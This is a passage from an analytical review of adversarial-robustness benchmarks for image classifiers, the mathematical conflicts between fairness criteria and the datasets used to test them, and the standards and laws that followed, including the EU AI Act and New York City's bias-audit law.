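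The averages also include many old and weak models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 5.9 points lower in clean accuracy than the best ordinary model. Even a gap of this size means many more mistakes. An ordinary model with 99.5% accuracy misclassifies one clean image in 200, while the 2024 record holder misclassifies about one in 16.

### Do small pixel changes matter?

All these scores assume that an attacker makes small changes to a picture. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system that fits this assumption and found no convincing example.

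Their examples are convincing. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag on it. People who stream boxing matches illegally crop the video or film a television screen, since their viewers don't mind an obvious change. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets can cover the license plate with fake mud. Spammers can create their images from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. A pixel norm also measures visibility poorly, since shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible but usually counts as a huge change.

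Gilmer's group also attacked the MNIST model from Mądry's group without trying to hide its edits to the images. Changing only the background around each digit cut the model's accuracy to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle caused an error after a median of six attempts and required no knowledge of the model. A person could still read the digits in both cases.

Gilmer and colleagues' simplest example is the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified pictures until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training usually makes this attack easier because it lowers clean accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defense that increases ordinary errors should count as making a system less secure unless its designers can justify the trade-off.

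Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with this part of it. He argues that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find and repeat them, and that designers should weigh clean accuracy against robust accuracy based on how often they expect an attack.

The leaderboard figures are enough for a rough version of that calculation. Suppose a share q of all inputs are attacked within the 8/255 limit, and the best ordinary model fails on all of those. Its accuracy is then 99.5 × (1 − q), while that of the robust model holding the 2024 record is 93.68 × (1 − q) + 73.71 × q. The robust model is more accurate when q is above about 7%. Most image classifiers probably face a smaller share of hostile inputs than that. A spam filter may well face that large a share, but not as small pixel changes.

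Researchers usually defend the small-change rules as a first test. Goodfellow and his co-authors meant them as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems. Croce's group calls robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient", and Carlini's group said much the same when they defended the limit in 2019. The logic is sound, but it doesn't show that small changes are the right place to start. If attackers can always knock over a road sign instead, defending against changes to its pixels first may protect nobody.

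The evidence is mixed on whether adversarial robustness carries over to other kinds of image damage. Croce and colleagues tested three adversarially trained models on images with heavy artificial fog. The models classified between 22% and 39% correctly, compared with 74% for an ordinary network. Robust models do better when accuracy is averaged over many kinds of damage, including noise and blur. The 2021 record holder gets 82.8% and an ordinary network 73.5%, although the record holder is also larger and was trained on extra data. Models designed for such damage reach almost 93%.

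Eykholt, Ahmed and Vaishnavi (2024) make the opposite criticism of the rules in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. They argue that researchers give the attacker too much power by assuming it can get past any protection outside the model. A real classifier is a small part of a larger system, which may have other defenses. Both criticisms can be true, because the standard attacker can be too restricted in what it may change while still being allowed to bypass too much.

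### Narrow field or hard problem

The leaderboard may have contributed to the slow gains by narrowing the range of approaches that researchers pursue. All of the top 21 models in the latest list contain a wide residual network, as the 2018 entry did, and most of the gains come from training it on more data or making it bigger. The entry rules exclude whole families of alternatives. A promising idea that scores 60% would also not stand out on a list where others score 73%.

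Adversarial training and wide residual networks were already standard before RobustBench existed, and by 2018 Gilmer's group had found well over fifty papers using the same small-change rules. The leaderboard therefore did not create these choices, though it may have made them harder to abandon.

The other explanation is that the problem is hard and the leaderboard made this visible. Its early version lists a defense from ICLR 2020 with a robust accuracy of 0.26% and one from ICCV 2019, a leading computer vision conference, with 0.28%. Without a common test, readers might have taken these defenses for progress. The scaling study also predicts slow gains from the current approach, with or without a leaderboard. *Position* (2025), which is pessimistic about similar work on language models, notes that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved after a decade and that many evaluations still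 lack rigor.

The difficulty of the problem seems to explain the slow rise in scores better than the narrowing of research does. The narrowing more plausibly explains what the scores leave out, such as attackers who ignore pixel limits. But much of that narrowing came from the shared formula, years before the leaderboard existed.

To test both explanations, researchers could give the excluded kinds of model the same effort and computation as the leaders, and have skilled attackers design an attack for each. If one of them clearly beat 73.71%, the entry rules would have hidden a better approach. If they all fell short, that would support the view that the problem is hard.

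Another useful test would be to run the ranked models on new photographs and under attacks not used in training. If the ranking stayed roughly the same, the gains would extend beyond one benchmark. *Auto-ART* partly does this by testing ten RobustBench models, with official scores from 43.21% to 70.69%, under three norms, and it reports failures that testing under a single norm misses. It would be more informative to know whether the models with the highest official scores fail less often than the rest.

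The hardest question is what researchers would have done without the ranking. Counting the defense papers that tried something other than adversarial training, before and after 2020, would be a start. If the number fell sharply only after RobustBench appeared, the leaderboard may have been the cause, but researchers could also have stopped trying other ideas because re-tests showed that they didn't work.

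## Fairness metrics, their conflicts and their test datasets

Fairness research has never had a standard benchmark like RobustBench. This is partly because researchers use many fairness criteria, and the most popular ones conflict mathematically, so improving a model on one can make it worse on another.

### Three criteria in symbols

The best-known conflict concerns COMPAS, the courts' program for predicting reoffending. Write Ŷ = 1 if a program of this kind labels a defendant high-risk, and Y = 1 if the defendant later reoffends. P(Ŷ = 1 | a) is the share of group a that the program labels high-risk, and P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, a) is the same share among only those members of group a who don't reoffend. The three main criteria for groups a and b are:

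- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | b). The program labels the same share of each group high-risk.
- Equalized odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, b) for both y = 0 and y = 1. Among people who don't reoffend, the program labels the same share of each group high-risk, and the same holds among people who do.
- Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, b). A high-risk label is correct equally often in each group.

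Equal opportunity, the criterion in the earlier loan example, is half of equalized odds, because it compares only the people who would repay.

Anyone with a list of decisions and outcomes can check these criteria. But *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, a report on a 2018 meeting of about 50 experts, points out that they protect only the average member of a group. Suppose a company gets 100 applications each from black men, black women, white men and white women, and hires all the black men, all the white women and nobody else. It has hired half of each sex and half of each race, so it meets demographic parity for both, even though it rejected every black woman.

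### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave an equation that links four quantities, each measured within one group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program labels high-risk.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program labels low-risk.
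- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk labels that turn out to be correct.

Equalized odds requires FPR and FNR to be the same in both groups, while predictive parity requires this of PPV.

The equation follows from counting people. In a group of N, pN people reoffend, and the program correctly labels pN(1 − FNR) of them high-risk. The other (1 − p)N people don't reoffend, and the program wrongly labels (1 − p)N × FPR of them high-risk. Since PPV is the correct share of all high-risk labels, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong labels for every correct one:

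(1 − p)N × FPR = pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives the identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups of 300 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and a program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in both.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 150 | 90 |
| Reoffenders labeled high-risk | 105 | 63 |
| Non-reoffenders labeled high-risk | 70 | 42 |
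| PPV | 105/175 = 0.6 | 63/105 = 0.6 |
| FPR | 70/150 ≈ 0.47 | 42/210 = 0.20 |

A person who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk in the first group as in the second, although the labels are equally reliable in both. The designers could lower the first group's false positive rate to 0.20 by labeling fewer of its members high-risk. But if they kept the PPV at 0.6, the program would identify only 45 of the group's 150 reoffenders, and the false negative rate would rise from 0.3 to 0.7.

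An exception is a program that never raises a false alarm, which is rare in practice. Its PPV is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group. The bank's model in the loan example was such a program, because everyone it approved would have repaid.

Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. The share of a group that the program labels high-risk is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR, where p is the group's base rate. With an FNR of 0.3 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups, the program labels 45% of the first group and 35% of the second high-risk. If the groups have the same error rates but different base rates, these shares can be equal only if 1 − FNR = FPR. The program then labels reoffenders and non-reoffenders high-risk equally often, so its labels don't help predict who will reoffend.

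### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's 2016 report compared the error rates of COMPAS for black and white defendants. It found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk, while black defendants who did reoffend were about half as likely as white ones to be labeled low-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was correct about equally often for both groups.

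Chouldechova checked both claims on ProPublica's data, which cover 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants from one Florida county, and found both correct. COMPAS came close to predictive parity at any cutoff of 4 or more on its ten-point scale, and its error rates differed between the groups at every cutoff. The difference was still large at a cutoff of 7, which some critics had said would be more suitable than ProPublica's cutoff of 4.

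In these data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Given predictive parity, the identity means that at least one of the error rates had to differ between the groups. If the false negative rates had also been equal, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was larger because COMPAS labeled a smaller share of black reoffenders as low-risk.

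So the imbalance doesn't prove that Northpointe built the program badly, but it still affects people. Suppose judges give one year to defendants rated low-risk and three years to those rated high-risk. With the false positive rates from the table, people who would never have reoffended serve on average 1.9 years in the table's first group and 1.4 in its second.

The base rates are also doubtful, because the data record who was arrested again, which depends partly on where the police patrol. If the police arrest black people more often for the same behaviour, some of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and none of the three criteria can detect this.

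### Scores instead of labels

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for programs that give each person a probability instead of a label. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
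- Balance for the negative class: non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the program predicts perfectly. A short calculation is enough to see why. Let s₁ be the average score of reoffenders and s₀ that of non-reoffenders. The two balance conditions make s₁ and s₀ the same in both groups, and calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. In each group, therefore:

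p = p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀, which rearranges to p(1 − s₁) = (1 − p)s₀

If s₁ is below 1, then p/(1 − p) = s₀/(1 − s₁). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If s₁ is 1, then s₀ must be 0, and the program is never wrong.

Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, so relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't remove the conflict. The theorem applies equally to a human judge who estimates probabilities.

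### Why one ranking could not settle fairness

RobustBench has separate rankings for different perturbation limits, but one model could in principle lead them all. A classifier usually cannot give different groups both equal error rates and equally reliable labels, so a fairness leaderboard would have to choose between the two. For a court, that choice is a moral and legal question about which mistakes are worse.

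A fairness score is also meaningless without a measure of accuracy, because a program that labels everyone high-risk satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. Researchers therefore report accuracy together with the remaining gap between groups, and look for the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both. They can claim a place on the frontier for a new method that is slightly more accurate or slightly fairer, and with dozens of criteria and datasets to choose from, they can easily find a comparison in which it does well.

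### Three old datasets

Researchers nevertheless settled on a few shared datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) covers 558 fairness papers from seven conferences and related workshops, from 2014 to mid-2021. These papers used 226 datasets, of which more than 100 appeared only once and a handful appeared repeatedly. The table lists the three most used.

| | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
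|---|---|---|---|
| Papers using it | 118 | 81 | 35 |
| Period of the data | 1994 | 2013–2016 | 1973–1975 |
| What models predict | Income above $50,000 | New arrest within two years | Paying every loan installment on time |
| Main faults | Artificial task; results depend on the income threshold | Arrests stand in for crimes; clerical errors; some inputs give away the outcome | No reliable record of sex; covers only people who got a loan |

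The same datasets were the most common at FAccT. Laufer and colleagues found that, of 75 papers there that used an existing dataset, 18.7% used Adult, 17.3% COMPAS and 10.7% German Credit.

The German Credit dataset stores sex and marital status in one variable. One of its codes covers both women who are or were married and men who are single, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from that code. A 2019 report corrected the original documentation's error about this, but Fabris and colleagues list several papers from 2020 and 2021 that still use the data to measure fairness between men and women.

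These datasets became standard mostly because influential early papers had used them. They also record race or sex, which many datasets don't, and reviewers recognized them. Fabris and colleagues suggest that using a familiar dataset also showed that researchers hadn't made up data to suit their algorithm. This is a sensible reason for one paper, but each paper that uses a dataset makes it more familiar, which gives later researchers a stronger reason to use it too.

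### The income threshold in Adult

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that used the Adult dataset. They wanted to know how much those papers' results depended on the dataset's $50,000 income threshold. Adult records only whether a person earns more than that, so they searched old census files for the source and reconstructed a version with exact incomes. It covers 49,531 people, compared with 48,842 in the original.

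In 1994, about 24% of Americans with an income earned more than $50,000, but only 12% of black people and 11% of women did. A model can therefore be accurate on these groups by predicting that almost nobody in them earned that much. An ordinary model was right for 85% of all people in the Adult dataset, but for 91.4% of black people and 92.7% of women. This is unusual, since models are often less accurate on disadvantaged groups.

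Ding and colleagues then moved the threshold between $6,000 and $70,000 and tested three well-known ways of making a model fairer. Equalizing the groups reduced accuracy much more near $25,000, which is close to the median income, than near $50,000. Papers that used only the standard threshold had made this loss look smaller than it would have been at a more typical one.

The researchers published replacement datasets from a newer census survey. The datasets cover five tasks, such as predicting employment or health insurance, for every state and for five years. Gaps between demographic groups varied greatly by state, and so did the effect of the fairness methods. A model trained in one state could become more or less fair when used in another, with no clear pattern.

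Researchers can now avoid Adult easily, but some still use the old datasets despite the criticism. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), which proposes standard information sheets for fairness methods, still reminds readers that all three are unsuitable as benchmarks.

### Cruz and Hardt's re-test

Fairness methods differ in when they intervene. Preprocessing changes the data before training, as in the method Zemel's group published at ICML in 2013. In-processing changes the training. Post-processing keeps the trained model but sets a different cutoff for each group. For a loan, one group might need a score of 0.6 and another 0.5. Hardt, Price and Srebro described a post-processing method for equalized odds in 2016, and many later papers claimed to improve on it.

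Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, suspected that two common errors lay behind claims that newer fairness methods outperform post-processing. First, researchers usually applied post-processing until no gap between groups was left, while the newer methods left a small one. Suppose a new method reaches 81% accuracy with a gap of five percentage points, and post-processing reaches 79% with no gap. The new method looks more accurate, but post-processing might reach 81% too if it were also allowed a five-point gap. Second, the methods often started from different models, so a better result could come from the model instead of the fairness method.

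To remove the second error, Cruz and Hardt reversed the fairness step, a method they call unprocessing. They took a model trained for fairness and chose the cutoffs that made it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This showed how good its underlying scores were. They could then compare all models on equal terms, pick the most accurate one, and post-process it to leave any fairness gap they wanted.

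They combined five fairness methods with four kinds of model where the software allowed it, and also tested each kind of model without a fairness method, for a total of 20 combinations. They trained each combination with 50 random settings, which made 1,000 models per test and 11,000 across 11 tests on six datasets. The main tests used the new census data and compared four racial groups.

In every test, post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat every other method at every size of gap, within the margin of error. The method by Zemel's group could make decisions very fair, but much less accurate. One of the best in-processing methods took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model and did no better than adjusting the cutoffs.

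The 2016 paper already contained a theorem that made this result likely. If a model's scores are close to the best possible, adjusting the cutoffs is close to the best way to equalize error rates. Other researchers had found theoretical exceptions, but these didn't show up in the real data.

Hardt helped to invent the method that won, so he was not neutral, although he and Cruz published their code and the results for every model. They tested only methods with usable software, which excluded most proposed methods. They also used only tables of personal data and one family of fairness criteria. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) describes two other studies. One compared 13 methods on images and recommended preprocessing instead. In the other, the effects of 17 methods depended on the task, the model and the protected group.

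Separate cutoffs can also be illegal. In American lending, investigators have avoided methods that set different cutoffs by race, because the law restricts the use of race in such decisions. A method that is less accurate than post-processing may still be useful if it doesn't require an applicant's race at the time of the decision.

### Re-tests in 2025 and 2026

Post-processing can also go wrong in ordinary use. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a popular version from the Fairlearn software package in eight evaluations, in areas including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. He measured the gap in the share of positive predictions between the highest and lowest groups. Post-processing narrowed this gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 0.05.

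Measurement problems explain all five failures in the high-gap cases. The COMPAS test data contained only seven Asian defendants and one Native American, so a few predictions could determine the result. When Narla counted only groups of at least 30 people, post-processing helped in 13 of the 14 cases. The remaining failure disappeared when he chose the cutoffs on data the model had not trained on. Cruz and Hardt had used large groups and separate data, which probably explains why they didn't see these failures.

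Narla's lending results are more worrying. Without the fairness rule, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. With it, the ratio was 0.97, close to parity. But the ratio doesn't show that the model also predicted far more defaults overall. The share of borrowers predicted to default rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% actually defaulted. Part of the increase came from the software's accuracy target, which Narla changed at the same time, so the fairness rule may not be the only cause.

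Narla is an independent researcher working alone, and two of his eight evaluations use the same law school data, so his exact counts matter less than the causes he found. He also cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who rebalanced hiring data until the usual measures showed parity. A disparity of about 10% remained when measured with data from audit studies.

Other researchers are checking whether a smaller gap leaves either group worse off, because a gap also shrinks when the better-off group does worse. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), for example, tracks approval and error rates separately for the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, over 20 random splits of the data for each of 32 tasks.

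Work on newer systems is repeating an earlier stage of the field. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) argues that research on reducing bias in image generators has no standard benchmark, that papers use improvised metrics which can hide damage elsewhere, and that the code for some important methods is unavailable. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) offers a common test for image classifiers and for models that handle both images and text, with up to 109 billion parameters. It also examines how training settings affect the results, an issue similar to the second error that Cruz and Hardt found.

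### What a formula leaves out

A more basic criticism is that these tests measure the wrong thing. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of a whole social system, such as a court and the people in it, and that researchers miss this when they study only a model's inputs and outputs. Even if a risk score meets every fairness criterion, judges may follow it for some defendants and overrule it for others. A model that suits one court may not suit another court or an employer. According to Laufer and colleagues, the paper became the most cited work in FAccT's literature on ethics and social science.

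Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) found in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* that research had concentrated on the model. Far fewer papers dealt with whether to build a system, how to define its task, or what happens after its release. They also asked 37 students with some training in machine learning to find the causes of a harm and suggest remedies. Many answered vaguely or proposed a remedy that didn't fit the cause. One team suggested that a child welfare program might treat black families worse because it had only three racial categories, but that wouldn't explain the harm.

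Metrics can be defended on the grounds that they let outsiders find harm. In 2020, the lender Upstart agreed with the NAACP, a civil rights organization, to let a law firm examine its model, which considered where applicants had gone to college. The investigators compared approval rates for black and white applicants and found a difference large enough to matter legally. They then tested different combinations of inputs and found a fairer model that was somewhat less accurate, but Upstart had replaced the original model before they finished.

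This case supports both sides. A simple comparison of approval rates revealed the problem but did not show its cause, and the search for a remedy was slow. The investigators also rejected the standard fairness algorithms without trying them, apparently for legal reasons. That is a poor result for a field that had worked on such algorithms for years, although it is only one case.

Selbst and colleagues are right that meeting a criterion doesn't make a court or a bank fair, but giving up metrics would make unfairness harder to prove, and laws that require bias audits depend on metrics. The evidence for using metrics to detect harm is stronger than the evidence for optimizing models to satisfy them. ProPublica, *Gender Shades* and the Upstart investigators all found real disparities by comparing simple rates, whereas Narla's lending model reached parity by predicting default for twice as many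 borrowers as actually defaulted.

### Incrementalism without a leaderboard

Research on fairness algorithms for tabular data has been incremental in much the same way as robustness research. Many papers claimed small improvements on a few datasets, some of which were seriously flawed. A large re-test found no improvement over a simple method from 2016. Familiar datasets and the need to propose something new were apparently enough to cause this, since there was no dominant leaderboard.

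The lack of a leaderboard probably made the problem harder to notice. Athalye's group broke most of the ICLR 2018 image defenses within months, while Cruz and Hardt's comparison came seven years after the method it vindicated. A common test that fixed the allowed gap would have prevented the first of the two errors Cruz and Hardt found. It would also have favored one fairness criterion over the others, perhaps unfairly, but a separate ranking for each criterion could have limited that harm.

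Many image defenses gave no protection at all, while the fairness methods that Cruz and Hardt tested often reduced the gap between groups, but no better than adjusting the cutoffs did, so the harm was mainly wasted effort. Image robustness did make measurable progress on its benchmark, from about 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10. Fairness algorithms have no comparable record of progress.

Fairness research shouldn't be judged only by its algorithms, because much of the work at FAccT consists of interviews, legal analysis and audits, to which these re-tests don't apply. Cruz and Hardt also tested only five fairness methods, so some of the others may really be better. Re-testing a random sample of methods on new data, with the same starting models, would help estimate how many are.

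The same pattern appears outside research on social harms. Cruz and Hardt point to re-tests in web search, recommender systems and image generation, where complicated new methods also failed to beat simple older ones under a fair comparison. This weakens the idea that entering the main conferences does special damage to a field like fairness, and suggests that such fields pick up the ordinary habits of machine learning research.

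## Technical standards and laws that followed

Standards bodies and lawmakers have written rules on both adversarial examples and bias. The rules borrow many of the researchers' concepts, but none of the main rules sets a score that a system must reach. The most specific is a New York City law that requires employers to publish a particular ratio. It has been in force long enough for researchers and state auditors to check compliance.

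### Robustness standards

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also known as AI 100-2, is a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to attacks on machine learning systems. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which together make up a threat model, and describes defenses. The guide is voluntary and sets no pass-or-fail test for models. Vassilev and colleagues wanted to give later standards a common language, so they kept to terms that researchers already used.

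The international standards bodies ISO and IEC cover robustness testing in their 24029 series. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys ways to assess a neural network. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), explains how to choose and apply formal methods, the kind of mathematical proof that certified defenses use. Because Part 2 deals with the method of proof, its users still have to decide how much robustness is enough.

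### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act has more force than these documents because it is law. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. The European Commission's *Article 15* page summarizes the main duty as an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. They must also take measures, "where appropriate", against the corruption of training data and "adversarial examples or model evasion", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

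The article sets no perturbation limit, standard attack or minimum robust accuracy, so a developer can't tell from the text whether 44% or 74% accuracy under attack is enough for an image classifier.

The article also treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity problem and uses "robustness" for resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, while machine learning researchers usually use the word for both. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms to the research. They hope to inform the benchmarks and measurement methods that the article's second paragraph provides for.

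Lawmakers have good reasons to leave numbers out of a law. A limit of 8/255 on pixel changes is meaningless for a program that reads job applications, and a better attack could make any required robustness score obsolete.

A vague duty is easy to meet on paper. The *Article 15* checklist that Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, offers to companies includes a yes-or-no item on whether they have completed and recorded robustness test reports. A company could answer "yes" even if its tests used only a weak attack.

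None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### Bias standards and Article 10

The standards on bias describe concepts and procedures in much the same way:

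- NIST's Special Publication 1270 (2022) distinguishes systemic bias, which comes from institutions, from statistical bias and human bias.
- ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) is the closest to the conference papers. It describes several fairness criteria, including demographic parity and equalized odds.
- ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) covers techniques for reducing bias at different stages of a system's life.
- IEEE 7003-2024, from the main association of electrical engineers, asks organizations to keep a "bias profile", a record of how they considered bias while building and using a system.

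None of the four requires the same fairness criterion for every system or sets a maximum gap between groups. A committee that did so would have had to choose between conflicting criteria, as the maker of a fairness leaderboard does.

Article 10 of the AI Act is binding and will apply from the same dates as Article 15. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take appropriate measures against them. The article specifies no fairness criterion either. Correcting the data also won't always resolve conflicts between fairness criteria, because Chouldechova's identity applies even to a model trained on perfectly accurate data.

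### The ratio in a New York bias audit

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) does prescribe a calculation. Since July 2023, an employer in the city may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor computes an impact ratio for each category of people:

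impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category

In the city's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%). The impact ratio for women is 0.470/0.480 ≈ 0.979. If every category had a ratio of 1, the tool would satisfy demographic parity. The ratio doesn't include data on who would have done the job well, so it can't show whether the tool satisfies equal opportunity.

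The auditor must repeat the calculation for race and for combinations of race and sex. The table shows some of these combinations from the same example.

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

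Men and women had nearly equal results overall, but the differences between narrower groups were much larger. However, the lowest ratio, for Native American women, depends on a handful of people. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have risen to about 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still include that category's number of applicants and selection rate.

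Many American employers compare such ratios with 0.8, the threshold in the "four-fifths rule" from federal guidelines on employee selection. A lower ratio is a reason to investigate possible discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't require tools to meet this threshold. In the City of New York's second example, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 on a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Local Law 144 allows the employer to publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

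For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each category that scores above the median of all applicants. This can miss differences among the top scorers, which can matter most. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above the median, but the ten highest scorers are all men. The ratio of the two shares is 1, but if the employer interviews only the top ten, no woman gets an interview.

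The law also leaves much of the testing to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the system, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino list unreliable data and the impact ratio itself among the subjects that need attention. They sell auditing software, so they know the practical problems but also gain from more demanding audits.

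### Who complied

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. Eleven employers had both.

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city defines this as relying on the tool's output alone, weighting it more than any other factor or using it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this definition, so two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance"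 for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, and the students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. But a later count also found few audits. By September 2024, 25 companies had posted audits and two of those had taken them down, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The city had received no complaints.

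*Null Compliance* found that only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study reported that many tools on the market fall below that line, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer in the sample had withdrawn a report with ratios below 0.8 before the search began. The researchers can't prove that employers hid bad results, but employers have a clear incentive to do so. A low ratio could help someone sue the employer, while the fine is at most $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 a day after that. Even a full year at the highest rate would come to $547,500, less than a large discrimination case can cost.

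Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller audited how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of them never reached the department.

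The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the department also announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases of all kinds. More technical staff could help with the audits, but employers would still be free to decide that the law doesn't cover them.

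Illinois regulates the outcome instead, so an employer there can't comply just by publishing an audit. Since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation in the state to use AI in employment decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

### Research, public pressure and the rules

One explanation for these rules is that lawmakers adopted the research after it became mainstream. The evidence is strongest for robustness. Researchers introduced the term "adversarial examples" in 2013, and the European Commission used it in its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, when the topic was well established at the main conferences. Public pressure is a poor explanation for such a specific phrase, since no scandal had made adversarial examples a political issue. Without the research, the Act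 would probably still have required cybersecurity, but it might not have named this kind of attack.

That makes it likely that research had an influence, but the influence of the main conferences is less certain. "Evasion", the other term in Article 15, appears in the title of the 2013 paper by Biggio's group, which came from the security community. NIST's guide also uses the term, and one of its main authors, Alina Oprea, is a security researcher who has published attacks on machine learning. If the main conferences had ignored the subject, security specialists might still have brought the same concepts to lawmakers, though perhaps later and with less authority.

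In New York, public pressure explains more. According to *Null Compliance*, the law grew out of earlier attempts to make the city's own use of algorithms more transparent. The City of New York lists employers, employment agencies, law firms, software developers and advocacy organizations among those who commented on the draft rules. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *NYC AI Audit Law* recounts that interest was at one point so great that it crashed the online hearing. The city describes its calculations as consistent with the federal employment guidelines, which date from 1978, decades before machine learning conferences took up fairness, so it did not need NeurIPS research to write the formula.

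Still, the formula had been available for over forty years before any city required employers to publish its results for their software. Fairness researchers may have helped change this by showing that outsiders could find bias in commercial systems, as *Gender Shades* did in 2018. The requirement to combine race and sex resembles that study's method, but legal scholars had argued for considering them together since the 1980s. The effects of research are also hard to separate from those of public pressure, because findings can create that pressure. The timing and wording of a law can't show what the city would have done if the research had appeared only in workshops.

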